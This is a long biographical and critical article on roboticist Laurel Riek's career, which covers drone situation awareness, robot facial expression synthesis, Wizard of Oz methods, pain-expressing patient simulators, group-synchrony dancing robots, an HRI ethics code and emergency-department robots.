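# Laurel Riek: a career in human-robot interaction and healthcare robotics

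## Engineering at MITRE and a doctorate at Cambridge, 2000 to 2011

Laurel Riek is a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of California San Diego, where Riek holds the David R. Miller chair and also has an appointment in emergency medicine. Riek directs the university's Healthcare Robotics Lab, which builds robots for hospitals, clinics and homes and studies how people work with them. Riek came to hospital work fairly late, after spending the first decade of the career mostly on drones, software for linguists and what a robot's face should do while someone is talking to it.

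### What human-robot interaction studies

Riek's field is human-robot interaction, or HRI. The usual definition, from Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz (quoted in Hart 2022), is that the field is about "understanding, designing, and evaluating robotic systems for use by or with humans". A robot arm that hands parts to a worker counts, because the worker has to guess what the arm will do next, while the same arm welding alone in a cage hardly does. HRI is also the short name of the field's main yearly conference, which two professional societies, ACM and IEEE, run together.

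Much of the work is experimental, and the methods come largely from psychology. Researchers put people in a room with a robot, or show them video of one, change something about how the robot looks or behaves, and measure how they respond. Each person sees one version of the robot in a between-subjects design and every version in a within-subjects design. The within-subjects design takes fewer people but gives them time to learn the task or get bored with it. Measures include questionnaires, reaction times and counts of gestures on video, and researchers often interview participants afterwards.

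Experimenters often want to study something that the robot can't yet do. They commonly run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls some or all of a robot that participants may take to be autonomous. A researcher can then find out whether people like a robot that nods at the right moment before anyone has built one, but a good result doesn't show whether a machine could pick the moment. Video involves a similar trade-off. Every participant sees exactly the same robot, but people may not react to a robot on a screen as they would to one across the table.

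### MITRE

Riek took a bachelor's degree in Logic and Computation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000 and started the same year at the MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit company that runs research and development centres for the US government. Riek worked there as a Senior Artificial Intelligence Engineer and Roboticist until 2007 or 2008. A faculty biography, UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *Laurel D. Riek*, gives 2007 as the end date, and a more recent biography gives 2008. The biography with a podcast interview by Moon (2014), in *A Code of Ethics for HRI Practitioners with Laurel Riek*, gives the length of the job as "eight years", which suggests 2008. Riek's papers fit either date, since Riek signed one from MITRE in March 2007 and the first with a Cambridge co-author came out in August 2008.

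Moon's biography mentions search and rescue robots, unmanned vehicles and natural language processing. The language work produced Callisto, a program for annotating text. Software that picks out the names of people and places in news stories learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, for instance by highlighting "Lisbon" and marking it as a place. In *Callisto*, Day, McHenry and colleagues (2004) presented the tool at a conference on language resources. MITRE's *About Callisto* lists Riek as one of three people on the primary development team and the US government as the funder. Callisto worked for any language that can be written in Unicode, the common standard for encoding scripts, and users could add their own labelling schemes. Teachers at the University of Amsterdam did so two years later. Their instructions, *Annotating text in LTP2006*, have students copy a small file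 into Callisto's task folder to load the course's own set of labels.

The drone work went further into how people and machines share a job. In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, a paper for the 2006 HRI conference, Drury, Riek and Rackliffe took issue with the standard term "situation awareness", which seemed too coarse for drones. In the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, it means perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and projecting where they will be shortly. Endsley developed the definition for air traffic controllers, who mostly sit in one room. A drone operator may know precisely where the drone is above the ground but have no idea that another drone is about to hit it, so it is hard to call that operator's awareness simply good or bad.

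Drury and colleagues answered by splitting the term up. For one person flying one drone, they listed what the person has to know:

- where the drone is relative to points on the ground, terrain, other aircraft and targets, and where it will be in a moment
- the weather near it
- its health, and other settings such as which camera is on
- how its own programming will react (a drone that loses contact may simply fly home)
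- its mission, and how much of the mission is left
- how far to trust it to carry out commands and send back accurate data

The drone needs its commands and any limits that people have placed on obeying them. For teams, the list also covers what the people know about each other and what information the drones have about each other. An earlier scheme for ground robots, which Drury had helped to write, included weather under the general heading of "surroundings", but that no longer made sense for a seven-pound foam aircraft.

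They then tried the list on notes from a ten-day course in which seven Air Force trainees learned to fly the Desert Hawk, a battery-powered drone with a four-foot wingspan. The observers had written down breakdowns, or times when a trainee had trouble completing the mission, and they sorted ten kinds of incident by the knowledge that was missing. Weather was a factor in three of the four crashes. One trainee picked a landing zone on top of a building after zooming in until the map blurred. On a night flight, two crews shouted and ran back and forth between their control stations to keep their aircraft apart, because each screen showed only one aircraft. Trainees also kept forgetting that one of the sensors reversed the camera controls.

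Drury and colleagues recommended adding wind speed and a better picture of the drone's location to the display. The evidence for their list is modest, because the same team drew up the categories and sorted the incidents into them, included only failures, and did not test whether an interface designed from the list would prevent any crashes. They also conceded that more information wouldn't have averted every problem. Still, the list is more useful to a designer than a general diagnosis of "poor situation awareness", because it identifies specific information the pilot cannot see, such as wind speed.

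Riek's last listed paper from MITRE, *Realizing Hinokio* (Riek, 2007), concerned physical avatars, robots that a person steers from elsewhere to interact with the people in a room. The telepresence robots in Riek's later work are similar. Riek collected candidate requirements and survey questions from the literature for engineers to use when designing or evaluating such systems, and tried them out on the fictional robot in the Japanese film *Hinokio*, through which a boy attends school without leaving home. A fictional case can show that the requirements are usable, but finding out whether a robot that met them would help anyone requires a real robot.

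### Moving a robot's face

At Cambridge, Riek joined Peter Robinson's group in the Computer Laboratory on a research studentship from the chip company Qualcomm. In *Affective robotics*, Riek, Adams and Robinson wrote that natural conversation with robots looked some way off, so people and robots might have to communicate through gestures and facial expressions in the meantime. That requires both recognition (sensing what a person expresses) and synthesis (producing expressions in return). Riek's thesis, *Expression synthesis on robots* (2011), is about synthesis. Riek and Robinson were already considering a use in care. Their poster from the period, *Designing Robots for People*, describes a robot assistant in a patient's home that helps to interpret and convey feelings such as pain, concern and encouragement between the patient and a visiting professional.

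Expression synthesis means making a robot or animated face produce expressions that people can read. The group started from recordings of natural human behaviour. One way to transfer an expression from a recording to a robot is to track points on the face. Software finds landmarks in each frame of video, such as the corners of the mouth, the edges of the lips, the eyelids and the ends of the eyebrows. It then has to separate head movement from facial movement, since a turn of the head shifts every point at once and would otherwise register as a large change in expression. It compares each point with its position on the same person's resting face, and divides the difference by the size of the face in the picture so that leaning towards the camera doesn't count as an expression. This gives a set of small displacements, such as how far the brows have risen or the lips have parted.

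The software then converts the displacements into motor commands. In the simplest version, each motor follows one measurement, scaled to the motor's range. Let *m* be the gap between the lips, *m₀* the gap at rest and *m₁* the widest gap the person makes. The jaw motor moves to the fraction (*m* − *m₀*) / (*m₁* − *m₀*) of its range, so a mouth one third open gives a jaw one third down. The software caps the value to protect the motor and smooths it from frame to frame, because tracking errors would otherwise make the robot twitch. Someone then has to look at the robot and report what they see in it, so the Cambridge group followed synthesis with experiments on people.

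The arithmetic is easy, but the mapping is hard because a robot's face doesn't have the parts of a human one. Dozens of muscles pull on human skin, which pulls on the skin around it, so a smile also lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Virgil, the toy chimpanzee head that Riek modified for the first Cambridge experiments, could move its eyes, eyebrows, upper lip, jaw and head. Riek and Robinson credited it with 18 degrees of freedom, but eight of those were for the head, which can only roll, pitch and yaw, so the usual engineering count would be lower. A face like this has no motors for the corners of the mouth, so someone has to decide, without help from the formula, whether to drop that part of a smile or convey it with another movement.

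There are difficulties on the human side too. Riek and Robinson pointed out in their poster that people and cultures differ in how they show a feeling, which makes even the original expression hard to classify. They also raised the problem of the uncanny valley, in which people may not accept a synthetic face that is neither clearly artificial nor realistic enough. Even a good smile is a mistake at the wrong moment, and Riek and colleagues thought that getting the timing right would take basic research on how people communicate with each other.

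Natural recordings of faces also need labels before anyone can use them, a problem similar to the one Callisto addressed for text. One of Riek's last Cambridge projects was a game in which online crowds labelled the emotion in video clips. The bibliography dblp's *Laurel D. Riek* lists it under 2011, a year after a paper by Tadas Baltrušaitis, Riek and Robinson on synthesising expressions from tracked facial points.

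### Experiments on mimicry, empathy and gesture

Virgil was meant to run without human control, from camera to motors. Riek and Robinson reported in *Real-Time Empathy* (2008) that they had not finished the tracking in time, so their pilot became a Wizard of Oz study, with the experimenter operating the robot from behind a one-way mirror. Six people from the Computer Laboratory told Virgil how they had travelled in that day and then described their first memories of Cambridge. The robot copied the head and mouth movements of three of them. With the others it ran in its factory "curious" mode, turning its head and moving its lips more or less at random. All six then rated nine statements such as "Virgil is pleasant to interact with".

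The mimicry group was happier, and Riek and Robinson reported a highly significant difference. That significance means little, because they treated the 54 ratings as if they came from 54 people, when six people had given nine each. With three people in each group, a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference. Riek and Robinson did call the study a pilot and warned against firm conclusions. The interviews are probably more useful. Four of the six people complained that the conversation was one-sided, because Virgil never made a sound in reply.

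In 2010, Riek, Philip Paul and Robinson published a fuller experiment comparing three versions of the robot. One copied all of a person's head gestures, one copied only nods, and one just blinked. The researchers expected people to be most satisfied with full copying and least satisfied with blinking. The significant difference they reported in their abstract was that men gestured more than women while talking to the robot, which does little to support the idea that mimicry builds rapport. A later study by another group doesn't add much support either. People doing a drawing task liked a robot no better when it moved in time with them, though that kind of coordination is different from copying a nod.

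The best-known question Riek studied at Cambridge was whether people feel more empathy for robots that look more human. Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues presented a short account, *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, at the HRI conference in March 2009, and a longer paper followed that September. In a web experiment, 120 people watched film clips of about thirty seconds in which humans mistreated robots, for instance by shouting at them or pushing them. The four robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. Participants said how sorry they felt for each robot and which they would save in an earthquake. They felt more empathy for the human-looking robots than for the mechanical ones. Participants' general level of empathy did not predict their answers.

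With only one robot for each degree of human likeness, though, the effect of likeness can't be separated from the effects of everything else about that robot, including its size, how familiar it is and what happens to it in the clip. Saying that one feels sorry for a robot also takes little effort. In *Feeling with a robot*, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin objected to the setting as well, since hardly anybody who works with a robot will watch someone beat it up. They had 180 people do an online task with either Pepper, a humanoid, or Panda, a bare robot arm, and described the robot to them in either human or technical terms. Neither the robot's looks nor the description significantly affected empathy, or whether people then did the robot a small favour such as signing a petition for it.

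This study was preregistered, and for collaborative work it should probably count for more than the 2009 result. It doesn't overturn that result, because the Berlin group chose a sample size to detect a medium effect and could have missed a small one, and because nobody mistreated Pepper in the study. A robot's humanlike appearance may well matter when it seems to suffer and hardly at all when it gives instructions. The Berlin group's exploratory analysis suggested that a person's own tendency to see human traits in objects might matter more than the robot's design.

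For the gesture study, Riek worked with the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, whose humanoid torso BERTI could move its arms at about human speed. For *Cooperative Gestures*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues filmed it beckoning, handing something over and offering a handshake. BERTI made each gesture to the front and to the side, both smoothly and abruptly, for a total of twelve videos. Sixteen people watched every video four times and pressed a button as fast as they could to choose the right response (follow, take or shake hands). Riek and colleagues dropped one participant, who kept running out of time and admitted to sometimes not feeling like cooperating with the robot.

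People responded faster to gestures made to the front, as expected. Contrary to the prediction, they also responded faster to abrupt gestures than to smooth ones, and the effect was large. Riek and colleagues took this to mean that abrupt gestures need less mental processing, perhaps because people expect robots to be jerky. They suggested that designers consider abrupt gestures where safety depends on people responding quickly.

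In the abrupt videos, BERTI made the stroke, the middle part of the gesture that carries its meaning, five times faster. Viewers may therefore have pressed the button sooner because they had the information sooner, rather than because they thought faster. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, the analysis also treated each person's four rounds as separate cases, sixty from fifteen people, which makes the effects look more certain than the data justify. Riek and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The robot was silent and shown on video, and several participants remarked that beckoning without speaking comes across as rude.

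Participants who were better at reading emotion from photographs of human postures were also quicker with the robot. A 2013 paper from Riek's next laboratory, at the University of Notre Dame, complicates that link a little. Cory Hayes, Charles Crowell and Riek found that people automatically process irrelevant gestures alongside speech when a human makes them, but not when a robot does. No later title on the laboratory's publication list, which runs to 2016, repeats the comparison of abrupt and smooth gestures.

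Riek also began organising workshops in these years. Riek presented at HRI Pioneers, a workshop for graduate students held alongside the HRI conference, in 2009 and helped to run it in 2010. The Virgil pilot had first appeared at AFFINE, a workshop on affective interaction in natural environments. Riek co-organised the third AFFINE workshop in Florence in October 2010 and co-edited its proceedings.

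By 2010 Riek's research was moving towards medicine. That year Riek and Robinson wrote about reproducing head and facial movement disorders on android robots and about using expressive robots to teach clinical communication. In 2011 they wrote about using robots to help people get used to visible disabilities. Riek took up a post at Notre Dame the same year and continued this work there with patient simulators, the robotic or virtual patients on which clinicians practise.

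## Assistant professor at Notre Dame, 2011 to 2016

At Notre Dame, Riek was Clare Boothe Luce Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Engineering. The Henry Luce Foundation's Clare Boothe Luce programme funds scholarships, graduate fellowships and new professorships in science, mathematics and engineering. Riek directed the Robotics, Health, and Communication Lab, and a fair amount of its work did not involve robots. The first two doctoral students to finish were Michael Gonzales and Cory Hayes. Gonzales designed tools to help cancer patients talk with their oncologists, and reference aids for resuscitation teams. Hayes studied how people react when a robot they are teaching makes a mistake, in the hope that robots could learn from those reactions. According to a 2016 University of Notre Dame page, Gonzales went on to Intel and Hayes to the Army Research Lab. Two other students were then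 in their fifth year: Maryam Moosaei, who worked on faces, and Tariq Iqbal, who worked on movement in groups.

### What the wizard did

Riek had run a Wizard of Oz study with the chimpanzee robot Virgil in Cambridge, and one of Riek's first publications from Notre Dame reviewed how the field used the method. *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (2012) covered 54 experiments published in the main HRI venues between 2001 and 2011. Researchers used wizards mostly to handle speech (72% of the experiments) and non-verbal behaviour (48%). They restricted what the wizard could make the robot do in 91% of the experiments, for instance by supplying a fixed menu of phrases, but restricted what the wizard could recognise in only 11%.

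The second omission matters because a person listening through the robot's microphone understands mumbling, sarcasm and half-finished sentences, which no speech recogniser of the time could do reliably. If the wizard answers all of it correctly, the participants have met a robot that nobody could build, even if it only ever says ten things. Wizards also make mistakes and improve with practice, but only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring wizard error and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand, which is two or three papers each. About a quarter used the method iteratively, as a stage in developing a system.

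As a remedy, Riek proposed 23 questions for researchers to answer when they write up a study. Some are routine, such as how many robots and participants there were. The more pointed ones cover who the wizard was, whether that person knew the hypothesis, how much training they had, and how the experimenter controlled for errors and for what the wizard could perceive and do. Others cover what participants expected of the robot before and after, and whether they found the simulation convincing. The question about the hypothesis would have applied to Virgil, whose wizard was the experimenter.

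Answering the questions in Riek's guidelines lets readers see a study's weak points, though it doesn't make the study sound. In *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on why people turn down free gifts from robots, the only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses. The paper follows the guidelines in disclosing this and describes two precautions, a detailed script and practice during a pilot. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) reports in a table based on the guidelines that the experimenter played the wizard and had to repeat one run because the robot malfunctioned.

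Indirect evidence suggests that use of Riek's guidelines has been patchy, though none of it scores papers against her 23 questions. Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, in *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations* (2016), read all 101 full papers from the HRI conferences of 2013 to 2015. Of the roughly 25 that used a wizard, five never used the word "wizard", and Baxter and colleagues often had trouble working out how autonomous a robot had been. They found more wizards deciding what the robot should say or do next than wizards standing in for something software could already do, such as recognising speech. They called for wider use of Riek's guidelines. Maure and Bruno, in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), cited a 2022 review which found that researchers rarely explain why they chose a given level of autonomy.

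Maure and Bruno also repeat two older objections that Riek's review had recorded. One is that a Wizard of Oz study is really an interaction between two people through a robot. The other is that the method raises ethical concerns for the wizard as well as the participant, since the wizard's job is to deceive someone. Researchers paid little attention to the wizard's side until recently. HRI's *Workshops and Tutorials* schedule for 16 March 2026 included a morning workshop on it, *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz* (2026), and the organisers listed Riek as a speaker. They wanted to know how wizards experience playing a robot and how that experience affects the results.

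### Patients whose faces show pain

Commercial patient simulators are life-sized robots that can breathe and have a pulse, but their faces generally don't move. Clinicians judge pain partly from the face, especially when a patient can't speak. Trainees who use these simulators get no practice at this, and may also get used to treating the patient as equipment. Janiw, Woodrick and Riek found a hint of this second effect in a short 2013 report on the University of Notre Dame lab's list. Nursing students' support for a patient's awareness of the situation appeared to fall as the students advanced in their training.

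In the survey chapter *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care*, Riek (2015) cited evidence that clinicians show bias against people with visible and invisible disabilities, and gave this as the motive for simulators with realistic faces. The simulators were meant to let clinicians practise face-to-face conversation with a robot that moved as a person with cerebral palsy or dystonia might.

Riek's group applied the face-tracking method from Cambridge to recordings of real patients. They didn't use animators or actors because both produce what they think pain looks like, and trainees might then learn the stereotype. Tracked movements from a person with cerebral palsy drove a humanoid robot head called Charles, and those from a person with chronic shoulder pain drove a virtual patient on a screen. A virtual face is easier to animate because its movements aren't limited by the number of motors.

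Gonzales, Moosaei and Riek's first account of the pain synthesis method won two prizes at a medical simulation conference in 2014, and a full paper, *Naturalistic Pain Synthesis for Virtual Patients*, followed that year. In 2015, Moosaei, Hayes and Riek presented a module that synthesized expressions on physical robots through ROS, a widely used collection of robot software.

The results of the main test came out in 2017, after Riek had left Notre Dame. In *Using Facially Expressive Robots to Calibrate Clinical Pain Perception*, Moosaei, Das, Popa and Riek showed synthesised expressions to 51 clinicians and 51 laypeople on a humanoid robot and a comparable virtual face. The clinicians detected pain less accurately than the laypeople, and both groups were less accurate with the robot than with the virtual face.

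The first result supports building such a trainer if it reflects how clinicians read real patients. It may not, because the study tested recognition of synthesised pain, and clinicians who have seen a lot of real pain might be quicker to reject an imperfect copy. The second result is awkward for the project, since trainees in a simulation room would be working with the physical robot. It is probably partly due to the limits of motors and artificial skin. Testing whether people can detect pain on a robot once also doesn't show whether training would make them better at detecting it in patients.

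Riek's own standard of evidence was stricter than this. In the 2015 chapter, Riek warned repeatedly about small studies without proper controls and argued that randomised trials should come before clinical use, so that robots don't displace treatments that work. In one trial that Riek singled out, 34 older Japanese women living alone received either a small robot that talked and nodded or an identical one that did neither. This control separates the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effect of receiving a new gadget. Riek planned a randomised trial of the expressive simulators with nurses in critical care, but as of May 2025 the bibliography dblp listed no paper by Riek whose title mentions such a trial.

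### Joining the dance

Iqbal worked with Riek on synchronous joint action, in which several people or robots coordinate their movements at the same time, as in marching or dancing. Most earlier research on robots that anticipate people had dealt with one person and one robot, often handing over parts. A robot in a group has to decide whom to follow, so it needs some measure of who is moving with whom.

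Iqbal, Rack and Riek (2016), in *Movement Coordination in Human-Robot Teams*, used a measure that Iqbal and Riek had published earlier. It treats each person's movement as a list of timed events, such as starting to step forward or clapping. Take two dancers, A and B, and one type of event. A makes it *m* times and B makes it *n* times. Let *a* be the number of times A makes the movement less than τ seconds after B, and *b* the number of times B makes it less than τ seconds after A. An exact tie adds one half to each. The synchrony for that event type is

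*Q* = (*a* + *b*) / √(*m* × *n*)

which is 1 if every event has a partner within the time window and 0 if none has. To combine several types of event, they average the *Q* values, weighting each by the number of events of that type that the two dancers made between them.

This example uses invented times and the study's τ of 0.25 seconds. Ana steps forward at 1.0 and 5.0 seconds, and Ben at 1.1 and 5.4. Their first steps are 0.1 seconds apart and their second steps are 0.4 seconds apart, so only the first pair counts, and *Q* = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. Both clap at exactly 8.0 seconds, which gives *Q* = (½ + ½) / √(1 × 1) = 1. With four steps and two claps, their overall synchrony is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 6, or about 0.67.

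A dancer's individual score is the average over that dancer's pairs. Suppose a third dancer, Cleo, has a synchrony of 0.83 with Ana and 0.53 with Ben. Ana then scores 0.75, Cleo 0.68 and Ben 0.60, so the robot should copy Ana to fit in with the group. The argument is that the most synchronous person tends to be in the middle of the group's timing, so matching that person keeps the robot close to everyone else.

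In the experiment, groups of three people danced with a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to Michael Jackson's "Smooth Criminal". The routine was two passes forward and back, a clap and a quarter turn, repeated until the dancers had faced all four directions. The robot can't clap, so it only turned. Four depth cameras tracked the people. Nine groups took part, and 24 of the 27 people had no dance experience. Each group danced once without the robot and then twice with it, once under each of two control methods, in an order that varied between groups. Participants didn't know which method was running.

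With the simpler method, the robot made each move at the average time the three people had made it in the previous round. With the new one, a computer picked the person who had been most in sync in the previous round. Around the expected time of each move, it monitored that person for early signs of movement, such as a shift in the shoulders before the body moved off, and then sent the robot the command.

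Group synchrony was higher with the new method in seven of the nine groups, and in 22 of 36 rounds. Iqbal and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test these scores for significance. The robot's mean timing error, relative to the average timing of the people around it, was 0.54 seconds with the new method and 0.70 seconds with the simple one. That difference was statistically significant but small (*r* = −0.18). Judging by the effect size, they tested about 600 individual movements as if they were independent, although the movements came from only nine groups. In seven groups, the session that most participants rated as more synchronous also had the higher synchrony score, which lends some support to the measure.

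The group scores for the two methods use slightly different formulas. With the simple method, the robot's part of the score depends on its synchrony with all three people, but with the new method it depends only on its synchrony with the person it was following. As the formulas are written, this difference can only lower the new method's score, because the missing pairs count as zero.

A more serious problem is that the methods differ in two ways. The new one chooses a good leader and watches that leader live, whereas the simple one relies entirely on the previous round. Tracking any dancer live might have worked as well. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that a robot performs better when it understands the group, but to show that, they needed a third condition in which the robot followed a dancer chosen at random. Even the better method had an average error of about twice the quarter-second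 window that the study used to define synchrony. Still, the study produced a working autonomous robot that moved with a group of people, which was uncommon then, and Iqbal continued the work with Riek in San Diego.

### A code of ethics for people who build robots

Riek worked with Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, on the ethical questions raised by working with patients and hidden operators. They presented their proposal, *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014), at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. They wanted to address a gap in oversight. University researchers need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, though even a careful board can miss problems specific to robots. Companies selling consumer robots in the United States mostly needed little or no ethical review. The code therefore covers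 product managers and marketers as well as researchers and engineers.

Riek and Howard left the question of how people should treat robots for a later, fuller discussion. They also avoided *Terminator*-style scenarios because they thought these drew attention away from everyday problems. In one of their everyday examples, a child grows attached to a therapy robot and loses it when the research grant ends. They wanted researchers to plan for this, since the loss could leave the child worse off than before.

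At the head of the code is what they call the prime directive. It is a general principle of respect for people, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity, and it says that a robot should treat people at least as respectfully as a human in its place would, as far as is feasible. Fifteen specific principles follow. They include:

- respecting people's privacy and emotional needs
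- predictable behaviour, status indicators and an obvious way to switch the robot off
- records from which a court could reconstruct the robot's decisions
- informed consent wherever possible
- a humanlike form only where the design needs one, and no racist, sexist or ableist designs
- careful use of Wizard of Oz methods, avoiding "Turing deceptions", in which people can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine or a person

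The last of these is in tension with Riek's 2012 guidelines, which ask researchers to report whether the simulation convinced the participant, because a convincing simulation is more or less a Turing deception. Riek and Howard wanted practitioners to manage the deception rather than ban it, by deciding beforehand what they will disclose and when, whether people can opt out, and what happens if the connection to the wizard fails. They also cited a British research council's rule that users should always be able to "lift the curtain".

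For robots that help disabled people to wash, Riek and Howard suggested switching off video monitors during intimate procedures and following rules about touch like those that human carers learn. Switching off the video is straightforward if a nurse is watching it remotely, but a robot may need its cameras to avoid hurting the person it is washing. The code protects privacy "to the greatest extent consistent with reasonable design objectives", but doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. A designer could claim to comply by keeping the camera running and storing nothing, or by using a sensor that doesn't produce a recognisable picture.

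An obvious objection is that the code will change little, because nobody has to sign it and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The companies with the most to gain from cutting corners are also the least likely to adopt it. Riek and Howard made a modest case for the code, calling for professional associations to endorse it as a way of encouraging "at least a minimum of attention to ethical issues". They also thought that ethics works better as part of engineering than as orders from outside, because by the time an outsider notices a problem the robot already exists. That is a reasonable argument for having a code, but it doesn't deal with a company that has no interest in one.

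Riek also looked at binding rules soon afterwards, organising a workshop at the 2015 HRI conference with Howard, the roboticist AJung Moon and the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Ryan Calo. Its agenda, which Open Roboethics published, included legal liability and the role of US regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. The field made slow progress on Wizard of Oz studies, the practice it could most easily have regulated for itself. Seven years after the code, *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) reported that the ethics of these studies were still under discussion, with no standard practice for handling them.

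### Awards

Riek won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation in 2013, according to *Selected Press*, a list on Riek's website. These grants usually last five years and go to untenured faculty who combine research with teaching. In January 2016 Riek was one of 56 scientists and engineers in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) Young Investigator programme, which funds researchers within a few years of their doctorate.

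The American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) named Riek one of its "20 Faculty Under 40" in September 2014. Riek had the Qualcomm award by June 2014, when Moon listed it as a "Qualcomm Research Award in Computing", but its exact date is unclear. It may be the studentship that supported Riek's Cambridge doctorate.

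## The Healthcare Robotics Lab at UC San Diego since 2016

Riek joined UC San Diego's Department of Computer Science and Engineering in 2016 as an associate professor. *Mission Critical*, a May 2022 university news story by Ismael, still calls her an associate professor, while UC San Diego's report on the 2024 HRI conference calls her a professor. She was probably promoted to full professor between the two, but the date is uncertain because university pages use "professor" loosely.

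Riek also has ties to the Design Lab and to the Contextual Robotics Institute, which connects robotics research in engineering, social science and medicine. Her tie to the Department of Emergency Medicine matters most for the research. The UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering calls it a joint appointment, while Riek's own biography uses only the word "appointments". In practice, it seems to involve working closely with clinicians. The lab's emergency robots came out of several years of design work with emergency department staff, who explained, for instance, that they treat patients in the hallways when the rooms are full.

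### Who the robots are for

In *Healthcare Robotics*, Riek (2017) set out what amounts to a programme for the new lab. She gave priority to three groups: people who use a robot for help with daily life or health, clinicians, and unpaid caregivers such as relatives and neighbours. She also included people whom engineers tend to forget, such as hospital cleaners, who might operate a disinfecting robot, and insurers, who decide whether to pay for one.

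At a workshop on healthcare robotics, people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and other conditions said they most wanted "a robot to change the oil". Riek took this to mean basic help with things like dressing, eating, using the toilet and housework. These jobs are hard for robots because they require dexterity, and a robot working close to a person has to move slowly. For clinicians, Riek favoured robots that fetch supplies, remove waste and help to move patients. The rate at which health workers injure their muscles and joints moving patients is three to five times the national average.

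Riek named five barriers that keep robots out of care:

- usability and acceptability, since people abandon robots that are hard to control or that advertise a disability in public
- safety and reliability, including the risk that a robot deceives a child or a person with a cognitive disability
- capability, since many robots work in a demonstration and fail elsewhere, and a 400-pound machine doesn't suit an 80-square-foot room in assisted living
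- cost effectiveness, which covers the disruption a robot causes as well as its price
- clinical effectiveness, or whether the robot does anyone any good

Riek's example for cost is a delivery robot that a hospital buys to save nurses time. At the busiest hours, people block its sensors, deliveries arrive late and the nurses have more work. Electronic health records had already caused similar problems. On clinical effectiveness, Riek repeated the 2015 chapter's advice to compare a working robot with the same robot not moving, rather than with no robot. The lab's later robots do fairly well on usability, but none of the studies below meets that standard of clinical evidence.

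### Robots in the emergency department

Nurses are well placed to notice a mistake before it harms a patient, but a nurse who challenges a doctor may suffer for it. In *Coordinating Clinical Teams* (2019), Taylor, Lee and colleagues reported on three months of design work and interviews with nurses from five US hospitals. They wanted to know how a robot might help nurses "stop the line", a phrase from car factories, where a worker who spots a defect can halt production.

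The nurses imagined a robotic version of the crash cart, the wheeled cabinet of drugs and equipment that staff rush to a patient whose heart has stopped. It would drive itself to the bedside, guide the team through the resuscitation, open the right drawers and help people position themselves so that they could all work. It would also object when a doctor skipped a checklist or broke the sterile field, so that the objection came from a neutral party rather than a nurse.

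It isn't clear why a doctor who ignores a nurse would follow a prompt from a robotic cart. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that hospitals had already introduced checklists to deal with this problem, and that the people at the top of the hierarchy were especially critical of the checklists. They hoped the "cool factor" of robots would help, which seems a weak reason to expect a different result. The lab's software could find and follow groups of people from a moving robot's camera, but detecting that someone has touched a sterile surface is much harder, and a false alarm during a resuscitation would waste time. The study is useful evidence of what nurses want, but it didn't test whether such a robot would prevent errors.

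Angelique Taylor, the doctoral student who led the study with the postdoctoral researcher Hee Rin Lee, later continued the crash cart work at Cornell Tech. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes three carts that a person steers remotely. The first delivered supplies, and the second also recommended them by opening drawers. After trying the second at a medical training event, the team built a third that used drawer lights, speech and alerts, and reminded staff of tasks.

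A robot that only delivers supplies has a simpler duty, which is to keep out of the way. Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, presented a method called SafeDQN for steering around urgent cases. The robot can't read a patient's chart, so it judges from video how ill the patient is, on the assumption that very sick patients attract more staff and that those staff move faster. The acuity score, or estimate of urgency, is

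*AS* = *v* × *P* / (1 + *T*)

where *v* is the average speed of movement in the video, *P* is the largest number of people in view and *T* is the number of patients under treatment in the department. Take invented values with five patients in the department. Six people moving at a speed of 0.5 give a score of 0.5 × 6 / 6 = 0.5, and two people moving at 0.2 give about 0.07. Because *T* is the same for everyone, it doesn't affect which patient scores highest. It does lower all the scores on a busy day, so with a fixed cut-off the robot would class fewer patients as urgent just when the department was full. Taylor and colleagues did say that each department would need to tune the cut-off.

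The software learns a route by trial and error on a map divided into squares. It gains 1 point for reaching the destination. It loses 0.04 points for an ordinary step, 0.15 for a step past a less urgent patient and 0.30 for a step past an urgent one. It also loses 0.25 for returning to a square, 0.75 for going through a patient's room and a further amount for leaving the map. Ignoring the method's discount on later rewards, a detour of six extra steps is worth taking to avoid one urgent patient, because the detour loses 0.24 points while passing the patient loses 0.26 more than an ordinary step.

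A neural network estimates the total reward that will follow from moving up, down, left or right from each square. After a move during training, the software compares the estimate with the reward it received plus the estimated value of continuing from the new square, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. One training move in ten is random, so that the software finds routes it wouldn't otherwise try.

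Taylor and colleagues tested SafeDQN entirely in simulation. They cut 689 short clips from YouTube videos, which they found by searching for hospital documentaries such as *Boston Med*, and placed five urgent and five less urgent scenes at random on each of four maps. Over 100 runs, they compared SafeDQN with random movement and with two standard pathfinding algorithms, A* and Dijkstra's. Across their published results, SafeDQN averaged about 0.06 penalties per run for disturbing urgent patients, compared with 0.19 for A* and 0.28 for Dijkstra's algorithm. Most of that gap came from one map and one of the two ways of measuring motion. SafeDQN passed less urgent patients more often than either algorithm did, a trade-off that the penalties encourage.

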